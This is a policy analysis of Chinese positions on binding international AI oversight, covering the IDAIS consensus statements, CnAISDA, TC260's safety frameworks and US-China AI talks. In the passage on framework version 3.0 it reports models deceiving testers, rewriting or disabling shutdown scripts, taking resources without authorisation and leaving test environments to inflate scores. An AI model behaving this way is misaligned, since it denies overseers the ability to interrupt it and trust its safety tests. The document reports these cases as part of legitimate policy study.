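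The dialogues first met on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four people from Chinese institutions signed the statement: Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The signatories warned that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability, including copies and modified versions of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would check developers' security and the safety of their models. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Nobody knows how to shut down every copy of a model once its weights are public, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models.

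National governments would do nearly all of this work. Internationally, the signatories asked only for a "coordination process", which some press coverage reported as a call for an international regulatory body. The Chinese text is stricter than the English in one place. Developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines in the English version, but in the Chinese they must show this to obtain the regulators' approval (*pizhun*), which sounds much more like a licence.

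The March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the strongest demands. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take actions that unduly increase its own power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

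The signatories proposed enforcing these rules through trade. Each government would register models and training runs above a threshold of compute or capability, and adopt requirements matching a global standard. International auditors would check whether a country's regulations met the standard, and companies from countries that failed could lose access to world markets. They would examine regulators instead of data centres, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines. A Chinese company could lose its foreign customers because Beijing's rules were too weak, even if its own models were safe. That would be a harsher penalty than the IAEA can impose by itself.

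They also wanted multilateral institutions and agreements to govern AGI development, "with enforcement mechanisms". They did not specify who would run these institutions or whether inspectors could enter a laboratory. They proposed to stop the most dangerous technologies from proliferating while giving everyone broad access to AI's benefits, which is close to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They began by noting that cooperation between scientists and governments helped avert nuclear war during the Cold War. Su and Jia's warning a year later about the nuclear analogy therefore applied to some of China's most eminent computer scientists as well as to foreigners.

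The thirteen Chinese signatories included people whose companies would have had to comply, such as Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed too.

Six months later, in Venice, the signatories described an international body in more detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that the body begin by bringing together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that states adopted a few basic measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires, which are warning signs that set off an agreed response. The authorities would also prepare for emergencies by reporting incidents and drawing up contingency plans.

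Later, the body could set standards and use verification to enforce each country's safety rules, with restricted market access as a possible penalty. The signatories called the body an initial mechanism and said states would eventually have to go further. They wanted a regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

Developers of advanced systems would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design was safe. Auditors would get enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. IAEA inspectors formally have similar access, but these auditors would be independent third parties, and national governments would require companies to admit them.

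The Chinese signatories also endorsed research into ways for one state to check another's safety claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The possible methods included mechanisms built into AI chips. Less than eleven months later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips. The signatories wanted methods that protected privacy and that all sides had tested, so their position is compatible in theory with the regulator's. But a Chinese official who wanted to adopt the Venice proposal would now have to overcome the regulator's suspicion.

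### Shanghai and London

According to IDAIS, the group's members stated in Shanghai in July 2025 that some AI systems could undermine their creators' efforts at control and had shown a tendency to do so, as the group had feared. They called for compulsory safety testing and monitoring, research into systems that are safe by design, and global red lines that states could verify. They wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification, a weaker role than the enforcement the group had proposed in Beijing.

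The fifth statement followed a meeting in London in April 2026 and is narrower. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories. The group predicted that criminals and terrorists with minimal resources would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They thought the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

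The group mainly wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, delay. It wanted this in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Each leading country would develop its own capacity to test models. Countries would also share warnings about attacks and coordinate on compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders to detect attempts to obtain the makings of a pathogen. The group compared a future AI disaster to Chernobyl, which set back the nuclear industry worldwide.

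Yao and Zhang endorsed delays that would be hard on Chinese companies, since open models are among China's main strengths in AI. The signatories thought delay particularly important for models with open weights, because developers cannot recall them after release. The group proposed no new international body, but this may only reflect its subject, since a new agency could hardly start work within the year the group thought governments had left.

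### Open letters and the *Science* article

Four Chinese scholars, Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi (now at Fudan University), co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Bengio and others, published in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted governments to set up well-funded expert institutions that could register frontier systems, monitor how companies used supercomputers, and halt development if a model showed worrying capabilities. Requirements would tighten automatically as AI reached agreed milestones. They also called for international governance, but their detailed proposals are mostly for national regulators.

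The open letters are shorter and much vaguer about institutions. Zhang and Zeng had already signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments have not done so, with less than four weeks left. The call's French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue among the leading signatories. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed as an organisation, as did Zeng's institute and the Beijing Academy of AI.

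The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which has Chinese signatories, does not name an agency in the appeal itself. In the answers to frequently asked questions, the organisers suggest that an impartial technical body "modeled on organizations like" the IAEA could check whether AI systems stay within the red lines. They warn that these answers may not reflect the views of every signatory, so signing the appeal does not necessarily mean endorsing an IAEA for AI.

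In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, listed Peng Zhang, apparently Zhipu's Zhang Peng, among the company executives who signed. This is the most drastic limit any of them has endorsed, but the statement does not specify who would enforce it.

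### How few ask for an agency

The table sorts the demands in the eight longer or later texts. It has no column for shared principles because all eight contain them. "An agency with powers" means an international body that could inspect developers or penalise countries for breaking the rules.

| Text | Red lines | Registration or reporting | Verification | Emergency body | Agency with powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
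| Ditchley, 2023 | Yes | National | National audits | No | No |
| Beijing, 2024 | Yes, five | National | International audit of national rules | No | In outline |
| *Science*, 2024 | Capability triggers | National | National | No | No |
| Venice, 2024 | Yes, as in Beijing | Common minimum | Research first, use later | Yes | Possible later |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Yes | Testing and monitoring | International coordination | No | No |
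| Red lines call, 2025 | Yes, for governments to define | No | Demanded, no method | No | No |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | One ban | No | No | No | No |
| London, 2026 | Cyber thresholds | Shared threat warnings | National testing | No | No |

Only the Beijing and Venice statements come near the last column, and 17 people from Chinese institutions signed one or both. Even those two omit most of the features that would make an agency resemble the IAEA, such as a founding treaty, a board and a right of entry. Both date from 2024. The signatories may have lost hope of an agency after the Trump administration took office in 2025 and rejected new governance bodies, or they may have moved on to more urgent dangers.

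### What the signatures prove

None of the regular signatories appears to be a serving minister, diplomat or regulator. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also helped steer *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on AI safety research. The report states that its contributors took part in their individual capacities (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

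Some signatories work close to the state. The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and he, Yao and Fu Ying have leading roles in CnAISDA, which represents China among national AI safety institutes. Two signatories in Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. They had more reason than a university professor to worry about the government's reaction. Their signatures are therefore better evidence that the government tolerated the demand for an international coordinating body, but not evidence that it agreed.

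The statements have circulated openly in China. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, published the Ditchley statement in Chinese, and later the London one. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a report on the Venice meeting, first appeared on the organisers' Chinese social media account. So the authorities did not treat the demands as too sensitive to print. But a notice on a university website, unlike an editorial in the *People's Daily*, gives little idea of what officials thought of the proposals.

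The organisers report that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines when the scientists presented them in Beijing in 2024, and that officials met the group again in Shanghai. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang said that governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in writing policy. He gave no example, and as a founder of the dialogues he has an interest in their being seen as influential.

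A few passages in official texts may match what the scientists have proposed. In Venice, the signatories asked states to recognise one another's safety frameworks. Ten months later, China's Global AI Governance Action Plan included shared platforms for "mutually recognized AI safety testing", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). This is fairly close to the Venice request. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive has signed some of the same statements. It adds, however, that the plan was issued in the name of the World AI Conference, not directly by the central government, and that no ministry was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

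In July 2026, three months after the London statement, the chair of the World AI Conference warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure and called for emergency response systems (*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Governments everywhere were worried about AI and hacking by then, so the chair's concerns may not have come from the London group.

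The timing rules out some other apparent successes. The Global AI Governance Initiative came out on the day the Ditchley meeting opened, so its demands for testing and human control cannot have come from the Ditchley statement. Zhang Jun had already made similar demands in July. The government and the scientists were probably drawing on the same debate, and the scientists may have influenced officials privately earlier.

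Zeng asked the Security Council to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions sixteen months before Xi and Biden agreed to do so, but the United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022. Similarly, China was making companies register public chatbots before the Ditchley signatories called for registration. China was mainly concerned with what chatbots might say to the public, while the signatories wanted registration to depend on how capable a model was.

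China's official statements have not included the demands that would be most important for an IAEA-style agency. The Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's 2026 speech include neither international audits of national rules nor penalties for countries that fail an audit.

A sceptic could say that the signatures therefore mean very little. Signing requires almost nothing of a professor, since he cannot deliver what he asks for. Western organisers run the dialogues, and a consensus text may include lines that a Chinese signatory accepted only to get others he wanted. Beijing gets scientists who make China look responsible while its diplomats commit to nothing. A ban on superintelligence would also suit China, which is behind, because it would stop the American companies first.

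Self-interest explains the superintelligence statement better than it explains the others. In the others, Chinese scientists endorsed international audits backed by loss of market access, checks built into chips, and delays for open models. Much of the burden would fall on China, and Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed demands that would have restricted their own companies. If China only wanted good publicity, its scientists could have signed appeals for training and open access, which its diplomats make regularly. The signatures are good evidence that serious people in China consider such oversight reasonable and can say so in public without losing their jobs.

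These endorsements are weaker evidence of how hard any of the scientists would push for international oversight within China, because most of the strong demands come from joint texts with foreigners. A signatory who argued alone, in an official Chinese newspaper, that foreign auditors should judge China's AI rules would take a bigger risk and give a much better idea of how far someone can press the argument in Beijing.

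## Where does China's policy establishment disagree about binding oversight?

At the end of July 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a Chinese-language interview with Xue Lan alone, in which he argued for firm human control of AI but did not mention foreign auditors. In Pekingnology's translation (2026), he sorted AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. He also said that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to "hit the pause button".

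When an interviewer asked Xue whether a pause could work, he instead warned that AI might start a cycle of improving itself with no engineers involved, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. Avoiding it would be a narrower limit than a pause, since companies could keep building better models as long as people stayed involved in the work.

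Xue did not say who should enforce it. The only penalty he mentioned for a country that ignored the UN's measures was "moral condemnation". Two years earlier he had signed the scientists' Beijing statement, which called for enforcement mechanisms and the threat of lost markets. He may have softened his views for a party newspaper, or decided since 2024 that enforcement was unrealistic.

Andrew Yao has been blunter at home, telling the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). So Chinese scientists can talk about extinction at official events, but neither Yao nor Xue would decide whether China accepts binding rules.

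### The institutions with a say

Several parts of the state would have to agree to binding oversight, and they want different things from AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an article for an American think tank concerned with technological competition, places them between "control" and "speed". The Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, are on the control side. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which does economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are on the speed side. The NDRC and MIIT help carry out the government's "AI+" programme, which aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

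Lee acknowledges that the two sides overlap. The industry ministry helped write rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises TC260, the standards committee. None of these bodies appears to have published its own view of what it would gain or lose from binding international rules, so the table's entries on this are inferences from their work.

| Institution | Likely gain | Likely loss |
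|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | A leading role in a new agency | Having to defend inspections at home |
| CAC | Warnings about dangerous foreign models | Sole authority over AI rules in China |
| Ministry of State Security | Limits on American hacking models | Secrecy, if foreigners enter sensitive sites |
| NDRC and MIIT | Secure chip supplies, if the deal included them | Speed, if licences delayed new models |
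| Military | Limits on American military AI | Freedom to develop its own |
| TC260 | A chance to turn its standards into world standards | Influence, if others wrote the standards |
| Companies | Easier access to foreign markets | Trade secrets and time |

The Foreign Ministry would probably gain the most from an agency, but it controls the least of what inspectors would want to see, since it neither runs AI laboratories nor regulates the companies that do. Sun Xiaobo of the ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side at the first government talks on AI between China and Britain in May 2025, and NDRC officials came with him, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. He would have needed the support of officials like them for any promise about data centres.

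Chinese companies have accepted safety commitments that leave enforcement to the companies. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, in which developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Singer and colleagues report that seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic version organised by an industry alliance under MIIT's guidance.

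Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese developers already do so much compliance work that they are less inclined to add voluntary tests for frontier risks. American companies, which have fewer rules to follow, have done much more of this testing. Most of the Chinese rules concern what a model may output, so a company can comply without finding out whether its model would resist a shutdown.

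### How soon is the danger?

Chinese experts who put development first rarely deny that AI could escape control, but they disagree with Xue about how soon it might happen. Xue said in July that both misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a long safety report that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

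If the think tank is right, binding limits now would slow a useful technology to prevent a distant harm. Xue's view implies that waiting could be reckless, because he also thinks AI advances faster than governments write laws. But he told the *People's Daily* that regulation has to be rigorous and cautious, which is partly why it falls behind.

The optimists' case also depends on confidence that the state can manage the danger. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The January 2026 safety report from CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, similarly presents safety as a core to build into the "flywheel" of AI development. Gao Wen put the priority on development more harshly, calling it paramount, while Zheng Yongnian put it more mildly, advising China to work on its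 engine now.

The fear of over-regulation has shaped Chinese law. In 2023 the government published a strict draft of its rules for generative AI, then issued a looser final version that gave development and safety equal weight. A later revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

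Domestic law matters for an international agency because the agency would need a national authority to work with. Chinese officials have not yet settled what Chinese companies must prove about a frontier model, and they are unlikely to let an international agency decide this first.

### Limits at home and on weapons

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, favours strict control of AI by the Chinese state. In September 2026 he published an essay in a journal affiliated with the CAC that set out six categories of AI risk. Lee stresses that Chen began with political security, including the danger that a fabricated video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen called for stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

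A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times emphasised a different part of what was apparently the same essay, Chen's warning that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different attitudes to an agency. If Chen mainly fears fabricated videos, an agency for frontier AI would do little to address his concern. If he fears American hacking models, he has a reason to want international limits on them. Even then, it would be hard to persuade him, as the minister responsible for counter-espionage, to accept foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

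China's rules for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, are also domestic. In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. Chinese standards let developers hire third parties to assess safety, but Reuters found no Chinese proposal for the kind of independent monitors that Anthropic advocates placing inside AI companies. Chinese regulators seem more comfortable with outside testers chosen by developers than with outsiders who have an independent right of access.

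No prominent figure appears to argue for binding limits on military AI alone, but the clearest specific limit Xi has accepted is a military one, his 2024 nuclear pledge with Biden. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the pledge and would consider extending it to other strategic weapons. In the English edition of the Tsinghua essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He also thinks verification problems and mistrust make deeper military cooperation difficult, and sees more room for cooperation on civilian risks.

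In the same collection, Qi Haotian writes that neither China nor the United States is likely to make concessions on military AI voluntarily. China has called for widely accepted rules on military AI under the UN, but its armed forces have shown little interest in restraint. Lee found hardly any support for restraint in their published doctrine, which has treated "intelligentised" warfare as a formal goal since 2019. The nuclear pledge is easier for them to accept because nobody inspects compliance with it.

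### CnAISDA, an institute without a staff

In February 2025, the experts most worried about loss of control gained an official-sounding platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

Singer and colleagues traced the origins of China's AI safety institute through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Chinese experts became interested in creating one after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" without specifying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites that looked like bids to be the national institute.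 That September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the UN naming a Chinese research network, but months passed before anything official appeared.

CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research institutes under MIIT. The government did not choose one body over the others. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the network's leaders. Fu Ying has been its public advocate, although its website did not list her in 2025. The network's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

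One of the MIIT institutes, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), is an odd choice for a safety network. It has done little work on AI, and it coordinates industry bodies, including the Chinese semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent the development side. If the second explanation is right, CnAISDA's own members disagree about how to balance control and speed.

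Fu Ying said the government supported CnAISDA, but it is unclear which department did so, possibly the NDRC. By mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's name also varied by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

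This loose structure is weaker evidence of official reluctance than it looks, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and a network was a convenient way to avoid offending the rival groups. The lack of testing is stronger evidence, because testing would have given the association some power over Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think the government gave its support mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, but they also believe that the experts' concern is sincere and that a 2025 speech by Xi may show the experts' influence.

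The document CnAISDA presented in Paris comes closer to proposing an IAEA-style agency than its structure would suggest. The association wants the international community to know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". It would keep the UN at the centre and give national safety institutes an active role, but it does not propose giving anyone the authority to stop a dangerous model. The English text sounds more like a nuclear treaty than the Chinese because it uses "proliferation" where the Chinese uses *fenfa*, distribution. The English also calls for early-warning "thresholds" for systems that may be catastrophic, while the Chinese calls only for early warnings.

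The experts also differ over open models. In a *South China Morning Post* article launching the association, Fu Ying conceded that open-source AI may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin later endorsed delaying the release of open models that crossed cyber thresholds. Someone who cares about safety could hold either position, but the drafters of a binding rule would have to choose between them.

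### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best public record of how official thinking about loss of control has changed. The committee published the first version in September 2024, partly to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). In that version, nobody could rule out a loss of control in which a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control.

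In the second version, a year later, TC260 added that such an AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it adopted "preventing loss of control" as a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in this version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

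TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. The committee drafted it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 warns about self-improvement, a trend it thinks has already begun, so it no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk.

TC260 lists deceiving testers, alongside making up facts, as a defect that models already have. The same entry covers models that take outside resources without authorisation, which the first version treated as a future risk. The committee cites industry reports in which some models rewrote or disabled their shutdown script, and others left their test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside it. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests less reliable,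 which would also be a problem for international inspectors.

The committee is much less specific about who should act on this. It promises to study "consensus" norms for catastrophic risks, wants WAICO to be a platform for cooperation, and hopes for a global framework soon. It also calls innovation and development the "first priority". It lists countries' use of export controls to cut off chips and software as a safety risk, so Chinese negotiators could cite the committee's framework when asking for chips as well as for human control.

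In the framework, TC260 criticizes closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. It presumably has American companies in mind, since many leading Chinese models are open. But the criticism could also support outside inspection, because a government that holds this view would find it awkward to argue that nobody outside China should audit a closed Chinese model.

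The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson described the framework's contents as recommendations, and turning them into detailed standards has been slower. China's first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, dealt with current harms. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. TC260 also published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 threats, most of them practical problems such as data leaks, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

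### Reading a debate that is mostly private

No Chinese ministry appears to have argued publicly with another about whether China should accept binding international oversight. Outsiders infer divisions from which risks officials list first, who leads committees and who attends meetings. For example, Zhou's laboratory has its own framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, so it is reasonable to think his appointment means that TC260 wants to take frontier risks seriously. He may also have got the job because he runs one of the country's largest AI laboratories.

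Ambiguous wording adds to the difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Lee points out that Xi's calls for "human control" of AI leave open which humans should have it. The same sentence could support either a ban on uncontrolled self-improvement or stricter censorship.

Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warns against mistaking a lack of public opposition for agreement. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But Chinese censors remove articles that question the state's aims for AI. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan criticised digital surveillance, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Company founders have seen Jack Ma of Alibaba disappear from public view for years after he criticised financial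 regulators. People can still complain about scams and lost jobs, particularly when they present their complaints as calls for responsible governance.

Those examples concern surveillance, finance and access to foreign AI, so they do not show that the authorities punish anyone for supporting international inspections. But they mean that silence cannot be treated as evidence either way, because company heads have little reason to say whether they would welcome an agency or dread it.

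Analysts disagree about how to interpret the official language. MIRI counts the new framework among the promising signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. Lee thinks the people worried about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

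Sheehan thinks Beijing has not made up its mind. People involved in the 2025 framework told him that loss of control was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. In the ChinaTalk discussion, he also described a pattern from the internet era: the party first controlled what people could say with a technology, then spread it through the economy, and only later dealt with its wider effects. He thinks China is just entering that last stage with AI. If so, some of the apparent disagreement between ministries is about timing, and a serious accident could settle it quickly.

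Chinese officials' reactions to Anthropic's Mythos model tested these readings in the spring of 2026. Sheehan heard that some regarded the model as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. A more sceptical analyst told Axios that Beijing had used its AI talks with the Biden administration mainly to learn about the United States, and had often sent diplomats with little technical knowledge. The doubts in ChinaTalk's account are about what Beijing thinks, while those in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) are about whether it is serious at all. The analyst suggested judging Beijing's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts to the next round of talks.

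## How do direct talks with the United States fit China's position?

In the next round of talks, held in New York on 20 September 2026, China's chief trade negotiator, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with AI and tariffs both on the agenda. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names no technical expert on either side, so it is still unclear whether Beijing meets the sceptical analyst's test of its seriousness. Within a week the two governments had agreed on an AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, even though China still says that AI should be governed mainly through the UN.

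### From Geneva to New York

Xi and Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. Chinese officials also protested American restrictions on China's AI industry, while American officials raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden.

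The one specific commitment of that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and Biden pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. They also said they would develop military AI prudently. The pledge still lets AI analyse warning data or advise the person who decides, and neither government could tell from outside whether the other had broken it. Both gave up little by making it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision. Still, China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington four months earlier, so getting any nuclear commitment from Xi was an achievement.

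Trump and Xi returned to the idea of AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese broadcaster reports that they agreed to hold a government dialogue, while Lim and Kok write that they discussed one without formalising it. Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless, but Bessent and He still met twelve days later.

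China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry led for China in 2024. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry referred the question to the "competent authority". The ministry that argues for the UN therefore doesn't seem to run the talks with Washington. Trade negotiators can bargain over chips and tariffs, which diplomats in New York or Geneva cannot, but a tariff dispute could also hold up work on AI safety.

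### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that their countries should each play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. China Central Television listed AI seventh among the visit's eight outcomes.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
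| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not in the list of outcomes |

The difference in names probably matters little for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But most researchers use the word for systems far more capable than people, so an official could later cite that meaning to avoid reporting an ordinary model's misbehaviour.

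The two accounts agree on nearly everything else, including what they leave out. Neither defines an incident or describes what a notice should contain. Berkowitz (2026) pointed this out about the American version in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither account includes inspections or limits on development. The militaries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication soon.

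On 28 September, a reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun that the dialogue was closer to the American approach, and asked whether it marked a shift in China's position and could provide a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Guo repeated the main-channel line and called the dialogue "an important pathway" for developing AI for good and an "inherent element" of stable relations with Washington, according to Global Times. He did not say whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework.

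In Guo's answer, the UN handles the rules and the dialogue handles the relationship with Washington. That division will be harder to maintain once the two governments start discussing rules. Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that the talks would provide "dual-engine" leadership for global AI governance, which doesn't fit easily with the equal decision-making Ma Zhaoxu had asked for at the UN. On 16 November, asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, Mao Ning again opposed "closed, exclusive" circles in AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The dialogue includes even fewer countries than that agreement, though Mao could answer that it denies nobody any technology.

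### Did the November round happen?

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries could compare testing methods without seeing each other's models.

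Xi and Trump met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese account does not mention a separate round of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or progress on the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the same summit the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

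A non-exhaustive search found no report that officials had held the promised round by 5 December. A caption in a 24 November column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still listed the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, counted the Shenzhen meeting as the round, or delayed the round until mid-December, when Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

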